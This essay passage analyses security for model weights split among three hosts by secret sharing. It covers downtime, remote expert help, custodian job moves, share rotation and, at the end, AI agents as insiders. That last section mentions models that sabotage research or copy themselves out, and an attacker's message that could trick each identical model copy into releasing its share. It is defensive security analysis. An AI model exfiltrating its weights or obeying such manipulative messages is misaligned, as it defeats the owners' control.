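Repairs take longer when the best engineer for a fault works at another host. With the simple multiplication method for Shamir's scheme, all three hosts must be working when the threshold is two, so the model stops whenever any one of them is down. If each host is independently down 1% of the time, the model is down for about 260 hours a year. If slower repairs raise each host's downtime to 2%, the model is down for about 515 hours a year.

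Hosts can share knowledge without sharing access. For example, an engineer at host A could write a repair guide that host B's staff test on a machine with no weight share. Live advice is riskier because B's technicians may type whatever the engineer dictates, and if they don't understand the commands, the engineer has in effect gained access to B.

The same problem affects escorts for a supplier's specialists. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department systems, with American "digital escorts" entering the commands. Some escorts lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft then said it would stop using engineers in China for that work. Employing a second specialist as the escort would be safer but would double the demand for people who are already scarce.

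An owner also has to restrict moves between hosts. If 15% of the 60 people leave each year, nine experienced custodians start looking for work, and the other two hosts are among the few employers that need their skills. A permanent ban would protect the shares but make the jobs less attractive, and some countries' employment laws might not allow it. Thiergart and colleagues propose post-employment restrictions for custodians in their draft but leave the details to a separate document.

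The ban could end once all the hosts had replaced their shares. A host could receive an eight-terabyte share over a 10-gigabit line in less than two hours, but proving that the hosts had destroyed every backup of the old shares would be harder. Replacing the shares every three months would still let most people change hosts after a reasonable break, which seems better than trying to enforce a lifetime ban.

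### One AI agent at several hosts

Hosts could use AI agents to do some of the administrators' work and have fewer people on shift. Developers already treat AI systems as possible insiders. Anthropic plans to monitor its internal development for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider threat. Their draft does not yet include specific measures against such models, and neither document discusses an agent that works for several weight-share hosts.

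An agent that can log in at two hosts should count as shared staff, because it can reach two shares. Giving it a different account at each host would not change that. Neither would running a separate copy at each host, if one person can instruct all the copies.

Separate copies of a model under separate control are a harder case because, although they may be unable to communicate, they have the same weights and therefore probably the same weaknesses. An attacker who finds a message that tricks the copy at A into releasing its share can try the same message at B. Two human administrators would be less likely to fall for the same trick. In this respect, the copies are more like the single signing interface at Bybit than like independent custodians.

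Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, though they may have learned from similar data and share some weaknesses. A safer arrangement would let agents diagnose faults and propose commands without access to the share, and require two people at the host to approve each command. The host would save less on staff, since both people would have to be awake and able to understand the proposed commands. The owner should be especially careful if the agent is the same model that the hosts are protecting, because its copies would then be guarding shares of their own weights.
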